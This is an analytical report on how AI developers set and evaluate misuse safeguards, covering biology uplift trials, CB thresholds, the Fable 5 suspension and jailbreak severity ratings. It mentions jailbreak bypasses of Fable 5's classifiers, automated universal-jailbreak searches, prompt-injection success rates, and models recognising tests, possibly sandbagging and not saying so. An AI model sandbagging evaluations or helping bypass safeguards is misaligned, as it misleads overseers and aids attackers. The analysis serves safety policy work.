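*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which took place in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the example.

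The study randomly assigned participants to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but all AI tools were blocked. Participants received safety training but no laboratory instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

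The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and succeeded about six days sooner on average. It also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

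Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than the main result. The estimate is consistent with the evidence that the AI group made more progress.

The trial was too small to rule out substantial help. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not get beginners through this work, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

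The remaining uncertainty is large for someone setting safeguards. Suppose that a person without AI has a one in 1,000 chance of making a weapon (an invented figure), and that the trial's estimates apply to the whole project. A 1.4-fold increase adds 0.4 in 1,000, and a 2.6-fold increase adds 1.6 in 1,000. The larger increase makes *H*, the harm from helping a malicious user, four times as large as the smaller one does, and lowers the best cut-off for blocking to about a quarter of its value. At the bottom of the trial's range, AI would slightly reduce the danger, and the developer would have no reason to block.

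The AI group could use models from the Opus 4 series, so the trial is also relevant to Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 in May 2025. Mid-2025 models gave beginners less practical help than their test scores suggested, but this result doesn't show that the decision was a mistake. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out significant help, and a trial with this range wouldn't have ruled it out either.

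### CB-1, CB-2 and the decision on Mythos 5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets *CB-1* if it can help people with basic training make known weapons, and *CB-2* if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 meets CB-1, and treats it as if it does. Settling the question would have changed little because the ASL-3 safeguards were already in place.

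CB-2 was much harder to judge. The rice exercise, the virus-shell task and the red-teaming all suggested that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold. Several experts said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. But the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it carried out plans even after identifying flaws in them. It also made mistakes that would have ruined a project if nobody had caught them. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to the threshold but had not crossed it, and said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models.

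Anthropic nevertheless gave Fable 5, the public version, much stronger biology safeguards than ASL-3 had required. The threshold is about whether a model can replace a specialist, but a model can also be dangerous if it helps people who already have one. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

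The decision makes sense in terms of uplift. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model raises an expert team's chance of success from 2% to 3% and a beginner's from 0.01% to 0.02%. Although the beginner's chance doubles and the team's grows only by half, the team's uplift is one percentage point, 100 times the beginner's. The model provides this uplift without replacing anyone on the team. A developer that waited for it to replace someone would ignore the larger danger, as long as there are fewer than 100 malicious beginners for each such team.

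Anthropic estimated that the remaining risk of catastrophe from new weapons was low but higher than for any earlier model. Its classifiers offer no protection if someone steals the weights, and Anthropic thought a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's abilities without the safeguards.

### Similar scores, different safeguards

The next decisions show how much depends on judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model matched Mythos 5 on automated biology tests and slightly beat it on some. Yet Anthropic made Opus 5 available to the public with only the ASL-3 protections. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and this time the company applied the heavier safeguards.

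| Model tested | Main evidence on new weapons | Has it reached CB-2? | Biology safeguards for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | Near the border; strong in the rice exercise | No, but a close judgement | ASL-3 and much wider classifiers |
| Opus 5, July | Similar to Mythos 5 on automated tests, weaker on other evidence | No | ASL-3 only |
| Mythos 5.1, early September | Modest gains, with the same main weaknesses | No, with some uncertainty | Same wider safeguards as Fable 5 |
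| Opus 5.5, late September | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 | No | Same wider safeguards as Fable 5 |

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, a newsletter review of that model's system card, asks the obvious question: if Opus 5 doesn't need Fable's biology classifiers, why does Fable? Anthropic's explanation, as the review summarises it, is that Opus 5 wastes effort checking its own work and misjudges the scope of a task, so it over-engineers. Reviewers had also complained of over-engineering in Mythos 5, so this weakness alone can't explain the difference.

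A better defence is that short tests may miss what makes the larger model dangerous. thezvi suspects that bigger models gain most on the most complex tasks, while virology tests consist of separate steps that a smaller model can manage. That is plausible, but it also means that the automated scores did little to determine the safeguards. The judgement that the larger model is more dangerous needs to be right, because Fable 5 passes blocked biology requests to Opus 5. If the two models are nearly equal in biology, this fallback protects much less than it appears to.

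### What a test can miss

Many older tests no longer distinguish between models because the best ones all score near the top. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation, but the company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic also plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that escapes safety screening, because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work.

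Developers can replace saturated tests with harder ones, as Anthropic did with Dyno's unpublished data. But harder tests cost more and take longer, and a developer that stops relying on scores must rely more on expert opinion. A saturated test still has some use, because once it can no longer support a claim that a model is safe, the developer has to find other evidence or add safeguards.

Laboratory work reveals problems that on-screen tests miss. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing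 cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have improved their results.

These findings support critics who think developers infer too much from test scores. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Models have improved since the summer of 2025, and people are getting better at using them. The trial also tested beginners, while the heavy safeguards on Fable 5 are mainly a response to well-resourced experts. A trial of expert teams would be more relevant to the decision to use those safeguards, but finding enough teams would be difficult.

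Models can also recognise that they are being tested, and might then perform badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or behave better than they would in real use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often recognised tests and didn't always mention this in its written reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

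So far there is little sign that sandbagging has distorted the results. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no sign of it. In an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic that test recognition wasn't affecting the results much at that point, but predicted that later models would recognise tests more often and say so less. A model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one, so test recognition mostly makes low scores less reliable. Developers most need low scores to be reliable when they want to justify lighter safeguards.

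The developer also has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5 itself, and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Outsiders also took part. The consulting firm Deloitte assembled a panel to test the model, Dyno graded the RNA designs, and independent experts graded the rice exercise. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design, which ran the rice exercise for Mythos 5.1, among the outside evaluators that tested Opus 5.5 before release.

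Outside graders make it harder for a company to inflate or hide a score. But Anthropic chose which weaknesses disqualified a model from CB-2, and it also writes the threshold, which it updated between its February and August risk reports. It could limit its own discretion by stating before the tests what combination of results would count as crossing the threshold. An outside panel could then apply that standard to the unedited evidence. Anthropic would then have somewhat less flexibility when a test turned out to be faulty, as several have.

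### Two results for every model

A developer that publishes only its results with the safeguards off shows what a complete bypass would make available, but not what an ordinary user can get. If it publishes only the results with them on, readers can't judge how much the model's safety depends on the safeguards. Suppose two models each complete 5% of a set of attack tasks with their safeguards on, but with them off the first completes 10% and the second 80%. They look equally safe with the safeguards on, but a complete bypass would double the first model's completion rate and multiply the second's by 16.

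Mythos 5 and Fable 5 come close to such a pair because they are the same model with different safeguards. On tests of writing attacks on software, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers passed the work to that model. The difference between the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scores is what an attacker would gain by defeating the classifiers, and it is a good measure of how carefully Anthropic needs to test them. Anthropic states which version it used for each test, so readers can see whether they have results for both or only one.

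Results from tests with safeguards and tests without them can each mislead when reported alone. In tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the finished product's extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. It was also the most willing to help with harmless and dual-use security work. Anthropic had judged Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards to be about as robust as Fable 5.1's, so the product may be much safer than the model was in these tests. But the low refusal rate shows how much the product depends on those safeguards.

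Publishing results from tests with the safeguards removed would help attackers a little in choosing which models are worth breaking into. But ordinary benchmarks already show which models are strongest, and a score doesn't reveal how to bypass a model's safeguards. Detailed biological findings are riskier to publish, so a developer could publish the ratings of the model's plans and share the plans themselves only with trusted reviewers.

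Some bypasses make a model less capable, so the help an attacker gets may lie between the model's scores with and without safeguards. GovAI recommends that developers also report how well a model performs after someone has bypassed its safeguards, which would measure that help more directly. Running harmless tasks with and without safeguards would show how much the safeguards reduce the model's usefulness to everyone else.

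Readers can compare developers only if several publish such results for the same tests. Developers currently disclose very different amounts. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

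## Whether it matters that other models can do the same

Tests on an unguarded model measure how much it could help an attacker, but the developer still has to decide what to compare that help with. Someone whom Claude refuses may get the answer from Grok, or from a model running on their own computer. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other available tools. Some people want developers to base the strength of safeguards on marginal risk, while others think it should depend on what the model can do, regardless of what other tools are available.

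*H*, the harm from helping a malicious user, depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success without AI, 0.3% with the best model already available and 0.32% with a new one. The new model adds 0.22 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 0.02 compared with the existing model. *H* is one-eleventh as large in the second comparison, so the best cut-off for blocking is about eleven times as high.

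OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so a rival's new release can't change whether a model meets the threshold. A baseline that includes current models changes with every release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question that developers might need to settle together.

### Why availability matters, and why it can mislead

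If attackers can easily get an answer elsewhere, blocking it protects nobody and makes the model less useful to honest users. Anthropic partly accepts this argument. According to its description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic wanted the classifiers to stop the model from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. It considered it low-risk to search for flaws that those models can find, but still blocked many of these searches as part of its safety margin. If many models can find a flaw, attackers probably can too, and the software's owner should find and fix it first.

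Anthropic doesn't apply this reasoning to everything. Fable 5's classifiers also block requests for help knocking a website offline, even though criminals can already pay others to do it. Anthropic prohibits these requests because they help attackers far more than defenders. This fits the blocking rule, *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*). When *C*, the loss from refusing an honest user, is close to zero, even a tiny *H* justifies a block. Whether help is available elsewhere therefore matters most for requests that honest people often need to make.

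If every developer reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each developer will release a model if it adds no more than 0.05 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, compared with what is already available. Ten releases that each add 0.04 points would raise the chance from 0.1% to 0.5% without any developer breaking its rule.

Weaknesses can also persist because each developer points to the others. Suppose two equally capable models both have weak barriers, and attackers succeed three times a decade. If both barriers were strong, they would succeed once. If only one developer strengthens its barrier, it prevents no attacks, because attackers use the other model. Each developer can therefore truthfully report that its own weak barrier adds no risk, even though the two weak barriers together allow two extra attacks a decade.

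There is fairly strong evidence that attackers have alternatives. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that measured the cost of bypasses in dollars, found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that an automated random search with no human guidance found 63 of the Grok jailbreaks and 18 of the Gemini ones. FAR.AI concludes that when one model refuses, an attacker can move to the next.

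But some attackers won't manage to switch, and others will get worse help when they do. Let *s* be the share of the harm that would happen anyway through other tools. Blocking then prevents only *H*(1 − *s*), and the condition becomes

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*(1 − *s*))

If *C* is 1, *H* is 1,000,000 and *s* is 90%, the developer should block when the chance of malice exceeds about one in 100,000. If *H* is only 1,000, the cut-off rises to about one in 100. The existence of other models is therefore a much better reason to relax safeguards against minor cybercrime than against an epidemic. For an epidemic, *s* would have to be very close to 1 before blocking stopped being worthwhile.

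### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, all users of a newly released model lost access to it for more than two weeks because of this disagreement. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and researchers at Amazon soon got past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), which relays Axios's reporting.

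The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models remained available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

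Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order, so its reasons can be learned only from officials and press accounts of the letter. The Miami Herald reports that the letter invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, adds that the letter relied on a rule about exports that might reach a "military-intelligence end user". These provisions explain the order's legal basis, but not what officials thought someone could do with Fable 5.

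Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration said it feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. The think tank CNAS (2026) says US officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed them. It reports that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

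Accounts of what happened before the order are harder to reconcile. An administration official told Axios that the government had pressed Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test Fable 5 before launch and had approved it. Both could be true if the request to pause came after the launch. Bove, citing Politico, mentions requests that Anthropic voluntarily take Fable off the market. Relations were already bad because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

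In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

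On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group that Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure the model had "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that the partners could test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant bypasses of those safeguards. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

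### What the weaker models could do

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's bypass had produced nothing that other models couldn't produce. The company gave the same work to less capable models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tested on that task, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

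If these results are right, the marginal risk from the answers in Amazon's report was close to zero. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* accuses the government of inconsistency for not acting against GPT-5.5, even though the same technique worked on it. That complaint is reasonable if the danger lay in the answers the researchers got.

The government could reply that the danger lay in the answers the bypass might have produced next. Fable 5's safeguards have much more to block than GPT-5.5's, so a way around them could matter more even if the first answers it produces are ordinary. Comparing the models' outputs can't settle this, so someone would have to try the bypass on tasks that only Fable 5 can do and see how often it worked.

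Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique cyber abilities. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, tested the safeguards used before and after the suspension and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is a striking endorsement because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, but the public has it through Anthropic, which benefits from it. CNAS wrote in late June that the severity of the bypass was still contested.

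Anthropic still trained the classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, despite the extra false alarms in ordinary coding. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration.

The fallback rule diverts a request to the weaker model when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H* − *W*). For these requests, *W*, the harm from the weaker model's answer, was about equal to *H*, so the cut-off rises to 1 and no request is suspicious enough to divert. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards blocked the request, diverting it gave an attacker the same answer from a different model.

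A better argument for the classifier is that nobody can tell from a request whether the search will find an ordinary flaw or one that only Fable 5 could find, so a developer that wants to block searches for flaws only Fable 5 could find must also block some that would find ordinary ones. But the new classifier was also Anthropic's response to an order that had taken its best models off the market, and Anthropic might not have accepted the extra false alarms otherwise.

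### Rating the severity of a bypass

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a bypass is. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale, and it published an early version in July. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Scorers consider four things:

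- *Capability gain*: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- *Breadth*: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill someone needs to turn a known bypass into a working attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Staff can raise it, for example if there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated Informational.

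In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is very similar to Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* points out the resemblance but found no confirmation that the draft was the source. The Forum scores each of the four criteria from 0 to 3. The first two describe how serious a bypass is, and the other two how likely someone is to find and use it.

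The table applies the Forum's scores to two invented cases. In the first, a widely shared prompt gets a model to write a program that floods one kind of website with traffic. In the second, a well-funded team spends months finding a bypass that lets a model both discover flaws and write malicious software as well as it could with no safeguards.

| Criterion | What 0 means | What 3 means | Shared prompt | Team's bypass |
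|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | Help similar to an unguarded model's | 0 | 3 |
| Scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort | 3 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs special access or very expensive computing | Anyone can look it up | 3 | 0 |
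| Simple total | | | 6 | 8 |

The team's bypass is much more serious than the shared prompt, though their simple totals are fairly close. Attackers can already buy what the prompt offers, so it scores zero for capability gain, which keeps it at the bottom of the scale however popular it becomes. The Forum doesn't treat a zero as harmless, and leaves such cases to a developer's usual policies. If somebody posted the team's bypass online, its total would rise to 11.

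Now suppose that, a year later, anyone can download a model with the same abilities and no safeguards. The team's bypass still works, but it no longer adds any capability, so its rating on the scale falls to zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led to a model discovering the flaw then would have been rated severe. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same bypass would be rated CJS-0.

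A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which bypass to repair first. It is riskier as a standard for how strong barriers should be, because one careless company can lower the ratings of bypasses found in everyone else's models. If a scorer counts what people can get from Grok after a $58 search for a bypass, many bypasses of better-protected models will look unimportant. Grok's developer could repair its barrier next month, and those bypasses would then be rated too low. It would be safer to count only what attackers can get without a bypass, or from models nobody can withdraw.

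Developers also have a stake in the result of the comparison. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that led to the suspension would score zero for capability gain and therefore count as Informational. Anthropic may be right, but a government is unlikely to accept the rating unless someone else chooses the baseline and checks the comparison.

By early December, developers still had no settled standard. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 against different bypasses and is inviting comments until December 21. Tom's Hardware notes that the Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 before then.

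### Models that anyone can download

*Open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are the hardest part of the baseline to reverse. Users can retrain such a model to stop it refusing requests, and run it without a classifier, an account or a log. The developer can't fix or recall downloaded copies, so any ability the model has remains available to attackers permanently.

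How long a closed model's safeguards stay useful depends partly on how far behind open-weight models are. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Two months later, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months. Both estimates predate Fable 5 and concern general ability. A model can catch up on ordinary coding tests but remain far behind at breaking into a well-defended network. Kimi K2.7 matched the results Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, but that is weak evidence that it could match Mythos 5 at its best.

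Even a short lead over open-weight models has some value. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage before strong attack abilities become widely available. If a barrier prevents five serious break-ins a month and open-weight models catch up after six months, it prevents 30 in total. It prevents more if defenders use that time to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find. This favours keeping strong safeguards on new abilities and relaxing them as the abilities spread. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also says that some of today's advanced cyber abilities may become everyday defensive practice.

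A safeguard that gives defenders a few extra months helps them less in biology than in software. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, whereas a country may need years to prepare for a new pathogen.

Safeguards on closed models can also push honest people towards open-weight ones, as Hugging Face found when its usual model wouldn't help investigate a break-in. Open-weight models can be easier to hijack with instructions hidden in a document or web page. The startup Gray Swan tested how often this works, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 tries 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia, compared with 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The difference matters to someone using a model to read an intruder's files, which could contain such instructions.

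OpenAI faced these questions as the developer releasing the weights in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Its researchers assumed that attackers would retrain the model, so they retrained it themselves before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and in cybersecurity, with practice on hacking challenges.

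The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the High threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't add much to what people could already download. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

The first comparison is about capability levels, and it would have supported the release even if no other open-weight model had existed. Only the second concerns marginal risk. If gpt-oss had reached High, OpenAI would have needed to argue from marginal risk alone, which is much more dangerous when nobody can reverse the release. At least the baseline was sensible, since it included models that also couldn't be withdrawn. The study shows what OpenAI's researchers could get from the model in 2025, but people with copies can keep trying with better methods.

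### When a rival lowers its barrier

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both include exceptions based on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements in a field if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities in that field and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

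These conditions prevent OpenAI from using the clause secretly or lowering its safeguards to the level of the weakest developer's. But OpenAI's safeguards could still end up only slightly stronger than that, and a third company with a similar clause could then treat them as part of its own baseline. The requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully increase may not prevent this either, because a series of small reductions can each pass that test even if together they would fail it.

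Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar exception. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little to the danger. It promised to then acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government to regulate. The exception required less of Anthropic's safeguards than OpenAI's clause does of OpenAI's, but it reflected the fact that a single company can't solve the problem by changing its own safeguards.

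In version 3 of Anthropic's policy, rivals' conduct helps determine when the company's remaining promises to delay development apply, whereas before it was only grounds for an exception. This is more realistic than an unconditional promise the company might break, but it gives reckless rivals more influence over Anthropic's safeguards when the danger is greatest.

A shared minimum would reduce that influence. FAR.AI published one, the *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, alongside its leaderboard. It lists attacks that any frontier model should withstand. The attacks are public and some developers already stop them, so a company that fails can't claim that the defenses don't exist. If Grok and Gemini met the standard, attackers would have fewer easy alternatives, and stronger safeguards on other models would prevent more harm. But the standard is voluntary, and it can do little about open-weight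 models, because users can remove the safeguards after a model has passed.
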